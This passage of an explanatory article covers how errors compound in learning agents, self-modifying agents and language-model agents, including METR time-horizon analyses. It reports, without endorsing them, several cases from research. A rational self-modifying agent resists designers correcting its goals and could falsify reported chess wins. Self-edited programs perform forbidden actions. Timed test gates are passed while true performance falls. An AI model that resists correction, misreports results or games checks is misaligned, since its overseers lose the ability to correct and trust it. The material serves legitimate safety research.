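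Hierarchical policies also shorten the chain. If each subgoal is 50 steps ahead, a 1,000-step task requires only 20 high-level decisions. In SHARSA, Park and colleagues' method, an imitation model proposes 32 subgoals and a value estimate picks one. The double version in the table also uses values to pick the low-level actions. SHARSA assumes that the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches, though the double version relaxes this somewhat. Adding a second level only postpones the problem, because a task 100 times longer would again need a long chain at the top.

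The third remedy, Long-Horizon Q-Learning (LQL), keeps one-step targets but adds a check over longer stretches. It uses the fact that acting as well as possible from now on can't be worse, on average, than following some recorded actions for a while and acting as well as possible after that:

best value now ≥ recorded rewards + γᵏ × best value k steps later

LQL adds a penalty when the estimates violate this inequality. If the earlier estimate is too low, training raises it, and a companion inequality lowers later estimates that are too high. Bad recorded actions do little harm, because they only make the right-hand side smaller, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy.

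On a humanoid maze with a limit of 4,000 steps per attempt, Abraham and colleagues report the following success rates:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1-step targets | 0% |
| 4-step targets | 38.4% |
| 16-step targets | 13.6% |
| 64-step targets | 6.1% |
| LQL, checking stretches of up to 64 steps | 75.7% |

LQL also kept the average estimate within the possible range, where one-step learning had sent it above 900.

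LQL gives up some accuracy when outcomes depend on luck, because it applies an inequality that holds on average to single recordings. If an engineer once merged a risky change without testing it and nothing broke, LQL may treat that outcome as the least the agent should expect. Abraham and colleagues found that LQL matched or beat one-step learning at every level of random noise they added to the robots' actions. But small, frequent disturbances are a mild test, and rare disasters could mislead LQL more.

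It's unclear how far these rankings generalise. On the same giant maze, with 100 million steps of data, Park and colleagues had a 91 percent success rate using 50-step targets, while Abraham and colleagues had 6.1 percent using 64-step targets. The two experiments used different discount factors, training losses and ways of turning values into actions. The discount factor alone could matter a lot. A one-point reward 2,000 steps away counts for 0.14 points with Park and colleagues' γ of 0.999, but only 0.00004 with Abraham and colleagues' γ of 0.995. Neither paper isolates the cause, and a remedy's success in one set-up is weak evidence that it will work in another.

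### Agents that learn from whole outcomes

All of these experiments used simulated robots or toy problems. Developers train many language-model agents differently. In one common method, the agent attempts the same task several times, a checker scores each finished attempt, and training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. No estimate is used as a target for another, so errors can't pass from one estimate to the next. Park and colleagues note that such biases don't accumulate in next-token prediction, and their study doesn't cover reinforcement learning on language tasks.

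This is a strong reply. Learning from whole outcomes sets n equal to H in the n-step formula, which removes nearly all the bootstrapping. It also avoids the bias from recorded actions, because the agent learns from its own fresh attempts.

During training, the average score of the group replaces the value estimate. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, the estimated value of the starting state is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.125, whether an attempt takes 100 steps or 3,000. But this average doesn't estimate the value of later states, so every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including mistakes that the agent later repaired.

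The difficulty is therefore noise rather than bias. If one careless edit lowers the chance of success from 50 to 49 percent, a developer would need roughly 20,000 attempts with the edit and 20,000 without it to detect the difference at two standard errors. In practice, what a model learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, which helps, but small mistakes with distant consequences remain hard to learn from.

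At work, the agent makes forecasts implicitly, through habits that training has reinforced and reasoning such as "a quick patch will save time here". These forecasts can be wrong, and the greedy bound still applies to an agent that acts on them. Only the factor of 1/(1 − γ) from learning disappears. If each forecast is off by at most a fixed amount, the loss grows in proportion to the horizon and doesn't compound. That amount may not stay fixed, because the consequences of an edit are harder to foresee over a month than over an hour, and agents can be poor judges of their own work.

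Bootstrapping may also return as tasks get longer. An agent that trains on month-long projects would get a score for each attempt only after a month, so developers have a strong incentive to score partial progress, for example by asking a model how promising the codebase looks after three days. These scores are value estimates. Their errors don't feed into one another if the scoring model learns only from final project outcomes, but if it learns from its own later scores to avoid the wait, the telescoping sum applies again.

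## The case that optimisation errors grow when an agent can rewrite itself

In the cases so far, the agent's way of choosing actions stays fixed during a task or changes only when developers train it. But if the codebase agent's prompts, tools and notes sit in the repository it maintains, it can change its own behaviour by rewriting them between bug fixes. The rewritten agent then makes the next edit, so one poor rewrite may lead to worse ones.

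### Why a perfect maximiser loses nothing

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built the model that later work uses. They wanted to formalise Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that an intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it.

In the model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose the next action. The initial policy π₁ picks a world action and a successor π₂, then π₂ picks the next world action and π₃, and so on. To stay unchanged, the agent picks its current policy again. The successor can be almost any program, so the model gives the agent far more freedom than a real one would have. If an agent with this much freedom makes no harmful changes, one with less freedom won't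 either.

The outcome depends on how the agent forecasts the value of a change. Each agent has a utility function, which scores every step between 0 and 1, and there are three ways to use it:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers that its text interface also accepts a command that sets its utility to 1 in all circumstances. Running the command guarantees the highest possible score, and afterwards the agent has no reason to play well.
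- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but forecasts as if its current policy will make all the later choices. The forecast is the same whether it keeps its code or wrecks it, so it may do either.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that the new policy will make the later choices. It doesn't run the chess command, because a version of itself with a constant utility would win fewer games.

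Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself, provided it maximises perfectly. At every step it actually reaches, its current policy chooses as well as π₁ would have, judged by the original utility function. The proof is an induction:

1. The first policy acts optimally, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy at step t acts optimally. Its action includes the choice of a successor.
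3. If that successor would act badly after some possible observation, then naming π₁ as the successor would have had a higher expected value. The choice at step t would not have been optimal, which contradicts step 2.
4. The successor therefore acts optimally too, and the argument repeats.

Under the theorem, the agent keeps its original utility function whether or not it is the right one. If the designers got it wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent might also tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes the evidence the agent receives but not its utility function.

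### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues keep this model but drop the assumption that the agent is perfect. They bound how much reward the agent can lose from step t onward, without discounting it for the t − 1 steps already past. This is the loss that would matter to someone who takes over the codebase at step t.

The table uses ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, so an agent can again earn at most 100 points from any step onward. The last row also uses a second discount factor, g = 0.999, which is the one the agent should have used. Under g, the agent can earn at most 1,000 points.

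| Imperfection | Most the agent can lose from step t onward | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices (an ε-optimizer) | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.5 at step 501, 100 after about 917 steps |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs about the environment | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 at every step |
| Wrong discount factor | about (2gᵏ − 1)/(1 − g), with k = −1/log₂γ | 867 of 1,000 at every step |

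The optimisation bound has a two-line proof:

1. Suppose the policy at step t loses δ points on average, counted from step t. Counted from step 1, that loss is worth γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent loses at most ε from step 1, so γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε and δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.
2. No agent can lose more than the 1/(1 − γ) points available.

To show that an agent can really lose this much, Tětek and colleagues construct one. At each step it can work, which earns a point, or idle, which earns nothing. It starts with π₁, and each policy names the next one in a list as its successor. With the example's numbers, the first 917 policies work and all the later ones idle. Counted from step 1, the missing rewards add up to

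0.99⁹¹⁷ + 0.99⁹¹⁸ + 0.99⁹¹⁹ + … = 0.99⁹¹⁷/0.01 ≈ 0.0099

This is below 0.01, so the agent qualifies as an ε-optimizer. At step 918 it has lost everything it could still have earned.

The other three bounds do not depend on t. An error of at most ε per step in the utility function shifts the agent's forecast of any policy's total by at most ε/(1 − γ), so choosing a policy by its forecast can lose up to twice that. Suppose one action earns 1 point per step and another earns 0.98, but the faulty function scores both at 0.99. The agent may take the worse action forever, which loses 0.02 points per step, or 2 points in total when γ = 0.99.

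The belief bound applies the simulation lemma with discounting. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities at each step can put a forecast off by almost 50 points, and an agent that chooses actions using such forecasts can lose twice that. In the worst example the paper constructs, one action is safe and the other has a 2 percent chance at each step of ending all future reward, but the agent believes that both have a 1 percent chance. If it keeps taking the dangerous one, it loses about two-thirds of the 100 points, somewhat less than the bound.

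For the discount factor γ, k is the number of steps after which the agent gives a reward half its weight. When γ = 0.99, k is 69. The agent then values the first 69 steps about as much as all later steps together, so it may accept losing a point at every later step to gain an extra point at each of the first 69.

A constant bound can therefore allow an almost total loss from the first step. On these numbers, for about the first 900 steps, an owner would prefer the agent with the growing optimisation bound to the one with the constant belief bound.

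The rows aren't fully comparable, though, because ε measures different things in them. For the ε-optimizer it is the loss over the whole future, while for the utility function and beliefs it is an error that can recur at every step. If the ε-optimizer also started with a possible loss of 2 points, its bound would reach 100 after about 390 steps.

### Where the growth comes from

The bound on optimisation error rises by a factor of 1/γ per step. With γ = 0.99, it follows the recursion e(t+1) = L·e(t), where L = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and doubles every 69 steps. The mechanism differs from covariate shift and bootstrapping because one mistake need not make the next more likely. Discounting gives late losses little weight when measured from step 1, so an agent can allow them and still count as near-optimal.

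The bound grows more slowly with less discounting. For ε = 0.01, it reaches its maximum after about 67 steps if γ = 0.9, 917 if γ = 0.99 and 11,500 if γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, the codebase agent could lose at most 0.2 of a possible 1,000 points at the end of its 3,000-step month. As γ approaches 1, the bound at any fixed step approaches ε, so the growth disappears. Without discounting, the same argument shows that an agent with a finite task can lose at most ε on average from any step onward.

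Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that the result is harmless for anyone who values later rewards less, since they lose only ε in total. They think this will rarely be the case. Designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, even though they still care how the agent performs later. The company that owns the codebase wants working software next year as much as it does now, so the late losses matter to it.

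The theorem also requires only that the agent be near-optimal at the start. If every successor were an ε-optimizer when it took over, the loss from that step would be at most ε by definition and would not grow. The agent with a faulty utility function meets this stricter standard because its forecasts are off by at most a fixed amount in every situation it could reach. Part of the contrast between growing optimisation errors and constant knowledge errors therefore comes from how the paper defines them.

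An agent does not need to rewrite itself to behave this way. A fixed program that counts its steps could work for 917 of them and then idle, with the same losses. When Tětek and colleagues compare self-modifying agents with ordinary ones, they assume that the ordinary agent keeps its initial guarantee, but a guarantee at step 1 alone does not ensure this. Self-modification does make the failure more plausible in practice. A developer can read and test a fixed program before deploying it, but can learn little about π₉₁₈ from testing π₁ if nobody has seen π₉₁₈ yet.

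The guarantee allows large losses in rare events, as it does in distant ones, because it limits only the average loss across everything that might happen. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first observation is a particular fault report. The agent may choose a successor that stops working forever if the report arrives. That would lose 99 points, but the average loss is only 0.0099, so the agent is still an ε-optimizer. An agent that rewrites its own tools could similarly drop the code that handles a rare database failure.

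Another objection is that the analysis covers only the worst case and gives no evidence that real agents choose successors that idle. Tětek and colleagues agree that most agents may not do this badly. They chose the worst case because it shows whether a formal guarantee is possible, and they consider such guarantees highly desirable for powerful systems. They also suspect that errors would show similar long-run growth in more realistic models, though perhaps much more slowly, but they haven't proved this. An agent whose errors are usually tiny and occasionally large would need a different analysis.

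The paper leaves open whether an agent that knows it makes mistakes would be more careful about rewriting itself. It points out that the agent's reasoning about its own mistakes is subject to the same error.

Finally, in the model, no one can correct the agent from outside. The paper responds that reliable correction of very capable systems is an unsolved problem, and that its result is a reason to work on that problem. This is probably the least realistic assumption for current coding agents, since developers can test each new version before it runs.

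### When every update passes the test

Testing each version would stop the errors from growing if the test measured the right thing. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* what such a test can guarantee. They model an agent as a program and the test as a gate, an automatic procedure that must accept or reject each proposed replacement.

The first result is that no gate can always give a verdict, never accept a change that isn't an improvement and never reject one that is. A candidate program could run the gate on itself, then give a wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right one if the gate rejects it. This trick fails if the gate sets a time limit for each candidate, because running the gate takes longer than the limit. The gate can then run every candidate within the limit and compare the scores.

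The time limit creates a different problem. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise the timed score and lower the true score. For example, an initial program might solve all 100 tasks in a set correctly but too slowly for the gate. Each update then makes the program fast on one task and breaks another that it had been solving slowly.

| Updates | Solved in time | Solved, but too slowly | True score |
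|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The gate accepts all 50 updates. The series requires only losses that appear after the gate's check ends, not deception or a program that refers to itself. In the codebase, the gate might be a ten-minute test run, which would pass an update that speeds up common queries but breaks the slow month-end report.

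The loss here keeps growing as updates accumulate, even though the mistake in the score is fixed. This does not contradict the bound on objective errors, which assumes that the utility function is nearly right in every situation, to within ε. The timed score starts out wrong by the full range, because it gives 0 to a program that solves everything. With an ε of 1, the bound is 2/(1 − γ), which is twice the reward available, so any possible loss falls within it.

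The growth also has a limit. The true score counts every task solved, including those solved in time, so it can't fall below the timed score, and in this series the two meet at 50. The error in the score disappears just as the program reaches its worst point, so a developer who checked only whether the two scores agreed would be most reassured by the last version.

The constant bound also assumes perfect maximisation, which the series lacks. A perfect maximiser of the timed score would go straight to a program that solves all 100 tasks quickly, which also has the highest true score. The damage comes from combining an incomplete score with a search that accepts any improvement. Tětek and colleagues allow for such combinations by adding the four bounds. Their sum grows whenever the optimisation error is above zero, so an objective error is guaranteed to stay bounded only if the errors in the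 agent's choices do too.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick test for each update and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. A longer run would reveal the drop from 100 to 99 after just one update. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing the updates learned the timing of the longer tests. The impossibility result also doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

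### What happens when agents inherit edits

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks failures across successive versions of a program. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that check permissions before acting, to make the programs more efficient. The original program checked permission on every request, but an edited version might store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changed. This change was safe under the initial rules and passed every test.

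The researchers then changed the rules so that, in one version, permission also depended on a grant further up the chain. The grant's owner could withdraw it without changing the token. The original program still worked, but many edited programs now carried out forbidden actions.

The experiment compared two ways of picking a program to run, across 48 histories that used archive and selection code from existing self-improvement systems. Picking by stored scores chose an unsafe program in 22 histories and still chose the same 22 programs after 100 edits, even though all 22 archives contained a correct one. Picking by current tests chose a fully correct program in all 48. On combinations of events that the tests had not covered, 6 of those programs were unsafe, compared with 24 of the programs picked by stored scores.

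An outdated score is an objective error, because it no longer describes what counts as success. Here its effect was large but did not grow. The number of unsafe programs stayed at 22, which is what the recursion gives with L = 1 and no new errors. The harm to users would still rise with every request an unsafe program handled.

A separate experiment tested whether a bad version makes later repair harder. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 unsafe programs that three weaker models had produced. In one branch the models kept editing the unsafe program, and in the other they returned to the original and edited that, with the same tests and feedback. After six rounds, 14 of the 42 programs were still unsafe in the first branch and 1 in the second. With the same 42 programs, two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed only a small difference between the branches. An inherited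 flaw can therefore make repair harder for weaker models, though stronger models can often remove it.

The same pattern appeared in longer histories of programs that ask a user for consent. Of 72 histories in each condition, 63 became unsafe at some point when the models edited the current program and 61 when they edited the original. Failures lasted much longer when each version built on the last. At the end, 33 percent of those histories were safe, compared with 90 percent when the models edited the original.

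The choice of what to run after a failed update also mattered. If the current program and all proposed replacements fail the tests, a common rule keeps the current program running. In all 14 cases where this happened with the stronger models, that rule left an unsafe program in place, while switching back to the original restored safety.

These experiments are good evidence that selection rules can preserve a failure, but they don't test the central worry about self-modification. The language model that made the edits never changed, so it could not get worse at editing.

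### Whether self-editing agents become worse editors

The logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine give more direct evidence. This system keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, shows a reasoning model a task that the agent failed, and has the agent rewrite its own code following the model's proposal. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyses the system's public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

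A typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. In a run that always continued from the latest working agent, whatever its score, the agent started at 20 percent and never exceeded 23.3 percent in 80 attempts. The full system, which favoured agents with high scores, reached 50 percent. A simulation also favoured high scorers but assumed that edits had no effect on average, and it reached a median of 51 percent. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from using the outside test to select agents rather than from good edits.

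The run without selection most closely resembles an agent whose successors no one checks. Its score changed by an average of 0.1 points per measured edit, which shows no sign of exponential decline. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the run discarded agents that no longer worked, and 80 attempts are few. In the worked example with γ = 0.99, an agent can lose at most 0.02 points after 80 steps.

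In the logs, the share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43 percent in the first half of the run to 55 percent in the second when agents edited themselves, although the system's preference for high scorers may explain some of the increase. When the initial agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42 to 23 percent. Edits by better agents did not raise the score more than edits by worse ones.

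A further experiment by He (2026) shows how a mistake can survive when a model revises its own instructions. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions by following written instructions that it could revise after seeing a failure. The instructions included a planted rule to write counts in words, which cut the model's score on counting questions from 90 percent to zero because the test expected digits. None of the 12 revisions made after failures caused by this rule fixed the problem. In six of them, the model blamed the failure on not having followed the rule, and two of the revisions stated the rule more firmly.

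Revising good instructions was also risky, lowering the score by 19 points on average, largely because many revisions changed a line that controlled the length and format of answers. In a second study, where the model couldn't edit that line, the average loss was at most 1 point. A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a developer can apply the same remedy by preventing the agent from editing essential instructions.

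### Making the gains add up

If developers test every update carefully enough, small guaranteed gains can accumulate instead of small losses. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that edit their own prompts, code and tools while the language model stays fixed. Its rule allows an update only if the measured gain on tasks the agent failed before the update exceeds the largest plausible loss on tasks it had solved, after allowing for measurement error.

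Each accepted update then has a guaranteed minimum gain, with a small probability that the guarantee is wrong. Over a run, the guaranteed gains add up, and so do these probabilities. If the probability is at most 0.05 percent for each of 100 updates, then with at least 95 percent confidence the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. The updates need not be independent, but developers have to refresh the test data after each one they accept.

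This level of care requires more testing as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains get smaller and harder to tell apart from noise. In the worst case, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the number of test runs needed to confirm an improvement. The rule can also reject many good updates. In an experiment on data-science programming tasks, Cai and colleagues generated 288 outputs under three procedures. Repeated tests on separate tasks suggested that between 26 and 39 percent met the target, depending on the procedure, but only 2 of the 288 passed validation.

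The guarantee also applies only to the reward that the tests measure. It extends to what users want only if there is a limit on how far that reward can differ from what they want. If the reward were Moser and colleagues' timed score, then with enough test data the rule could accept all 50 of their updates while the true score fell by half.

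## Do language-model agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't come back from. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

People often apply the same argument to an agent's steps. With e = 1 percent, an agent gets through 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Its chance of success halves every 69 steps and falls to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

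The formula assumes that errors are independent, that e is the same at every step and that the agent never repairs an error. Let eₜ be the hazard rate at step t, meaning the chance of a fatal error there given none so far. The chance of surviving n steps is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not the errors are independent. This product declines exponentially if the rate is constant, even without independence. If the rate instead starts at 1/100 and falls to 1/101, 1/102 and so on, the product is 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 …, which cancels to 99/(n + 99). That agent has about a 50 percent chance of success after 100 steps and 9 percent after 1,000.

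Repairing errors can lower the failure rate while leaving it constant over the task. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, e drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the half-life rises to 693 steps. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time makes about seven unrepaired fatal errors per million tokens. The formula doesn't show whether agents can achieve that rate, so it doesn't show that long tasks are beyond them.

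With a constant hazard, the agent is no more likely to go wrong at step 500 than at step 5, so this also isn't compounding in the sense used so far. Errors could compound through self-conditioning, where a model becomes more likely to err when its context contains its own earlier errors. Compounding would make the hazard rise during the task, so several researchers have tried to estimate the hazard from data on how success declines with task length.

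### How METR measures time horizons

Most of that data comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI agents on the same ones. For each agent they fitted a curve that is equivalent to

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

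Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β = 1 and h is two hours, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. A long task also has to be a single unit of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The curve applies directly to a month-long database migration because it is one long task, but a month of unrelated bug fixes is many short tasks, and the codebase agent loses little when one fails.

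Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the agent solves most of the tasks, and few of the remaining ones are very long. Many of those long tasks also have human times that were guessed rather than measured. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as still rising fast and getting harder to measure. A single horizon figure probably no longer means much for the strongest current models.

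The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which could turn a 12-hour horizon into 5 or 28 hours.

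### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents in METR's data fail at a constant rate per minute of human work. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, as for a radioactive atom:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

A constant failure rate would explain why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50 percent chance of finishing each day's work, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing both days' work.

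The constant-rate model has a single parameter, so the 50 percent horizon determines all the others. The 80 percent horizon should be log 0.8/log 0.5 = 0.32 times as long, and the 99 percent horizon about one-seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. Across six agents, Ord's curve fit the data about as well as METR's did, with one fewer parameter. Ord judged the fit from plots and called for a formal test.

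Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better, perhaps because they repair more of their mistakes. They succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20 percent. Ord also pointed out that the human data pool people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard.

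### The case for a falling hazard

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relies on another analyst's fits of the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter, k, to the half-life model:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises as the task goes on when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1. Most were around 0.6, so their hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Newer models had lower hazards at every stage but about the same k as older ones. For people, k was about 0.37, so their hazard falls faster than the models' does.

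The choice of curve matters little near the 50 percent horizon but a lot elsewhere. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, counting a working month as 160 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 24 hours | Success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 25% | 0.01% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 35% | 4% |
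| METR's curve, β = 1 | 3 hours | 7 minutes | 33% | 7% |

For a given 50 percent horizon, an agent with a falling hazard succeeds more often on very long tasks, such as the month-long migration, and less often on short ones than an agent with a constant hazard. Fitted to METR's data, the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts. METR's curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible starting assumption. He concludes that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

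### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

All of these curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones. METR's data show whether an agent completed a 30-minute task and whether it completed a four-hour task, but not whether its failure rate changed between the first and fourth hours of the longer one. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the curve can show a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall within any single task.

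Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent fails at a constant rate within each group, with a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50 percent chance of getting through each hour of a hard one.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
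| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 18% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 12% |

The average failure rate moves towards the easy rate of 10 percent because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent gets safer as it works. The same effect appears in human death rates, which can level off in old age partly because the frailest people have already died.

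Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how serious it is. Whenever METR's β is 1 or less, a mix of tasks with constant hazards can produce the curve exactly, and so can a mix of tasks whose hazards all rise. A steeper curve, with β above 1, rules out constant and falling hazards in Zhao's model, but no curve of this kind can rule out rising ones. When Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that persuaded Ord, although every task's hazard was constant.

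### What repeated runs add

Running an agent on the same task more than once helps separate the two explanations. If tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, the agent will tend to succeed repeatedly on some and fail repeatedly on others. If they are equally hard, one success on a task shouldn't make another more likely.

In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and all tasks share a shape k:

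chance of success = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here s is a fixed length of time that sets the scale. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is this expression squared. Squaring doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task longer by a factor c:

e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(ct/s)^k), where c = 2^(1/k)

This holds for every Z, so it also holds for any mix of tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The share of tasks on which both runs succeed at length t must equal the share on which a single run succeeds at length ct. If hazards are constant, c = 2. In the example, both runs succeed on 53 percent of one-hour tasks (the average of 0.9² and 0.5²), which is also the single-run success rate at two hours. A falling hazard makes c larger than 2 (3.2 for k = 0.6), and a rising hazard makes it smaller.

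Different hazards can produce the same averages but different results when the agent runs each task twice. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, the decline in the table would reflect a real fall in the hazard, and both runs would succeed on 0.7² = 49 percent of the tasks. If the agent always solved 70 percent of the one-hour tasks and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed on 70 percent, and c would be 1.

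METR's results for GPT-5 lie between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would succeed in half of all runs, and two runs would both succeed on about 42 percent of tasks, compared with 25 percent if every task were equally hard. A second attempt would also help less, with GPT-5 solving about 58 percent of tasks at least once instead of 75 percent.

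Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs, which cover 170 tasks in the original set and 228 in the newer one, with 155 in both. The confidence interval for c did not lie entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so the data give no good evidence of a falling hazard. But many intervals include 2, so the data don't rule out a falling hazard for every model.

The results for the strongest models suggest a rising hazard. In the original set, the five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had estimated c values from 1.2 to 1.4, and every interval ended below 1.8. In the newer set, the interval was below 2 for nine of the ten models with horizons that long in the main analysis. But when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard.

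Runs that METR launched in the same batch might succeed or fail together because of a shared technical fault, which would push c down and make a hazard seem to rise. The figures for the original set therefore come from pairs of runs in different batches. In the newer set, only five of the ten models had enough such pairs, and the intervals for three of those five stayed below 2. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 1.2 to 2.1. Other problems could remain, such as METR rerunning difficult long tasks more often than others.

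Interpreting c as a change during a task also assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for three more hours. METR's data can't confirm this because METR never tested the same task at several lengths. The difficulty of a task may instead grow faster than the time a person needs for it. A bug that takes a person four hours could be ten times harder for the agent, from the first minute, than a bug that takes one hour.

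Human time does seem to be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how the two were related across 228 tasks and 26 systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with human time outside that range. If each human minute carried the same risk of failure for every task, an agent that completed 90 percent of two-minute tasks would complete 21 percent of 30-minute ones. Some of the curvature that analysts have attributed to changing hazards may therefore come from measuring task length in human minutes.

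Zhao's results remove the main support for a falling hazard, but the support for a rising hazard is weaker because it depends on which human completion times one trusts. A better experiment would cut one long task into versions of different lengths, run each version many times and plant errors at chosen points. This would show whether an agent that has worked for three hours fails more often in the fourth.

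### Success rates inside OpenAI

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how the company's own researchers use coding agents in their work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed the following shares of tasks without human intervention:

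| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the hazard were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. October's 46 percent success rate would have fallen to about 21 percent in the longer band, and March's 23 percent to about 5 percent. Success fell much less in both months, which is consistent with a falling hazard.

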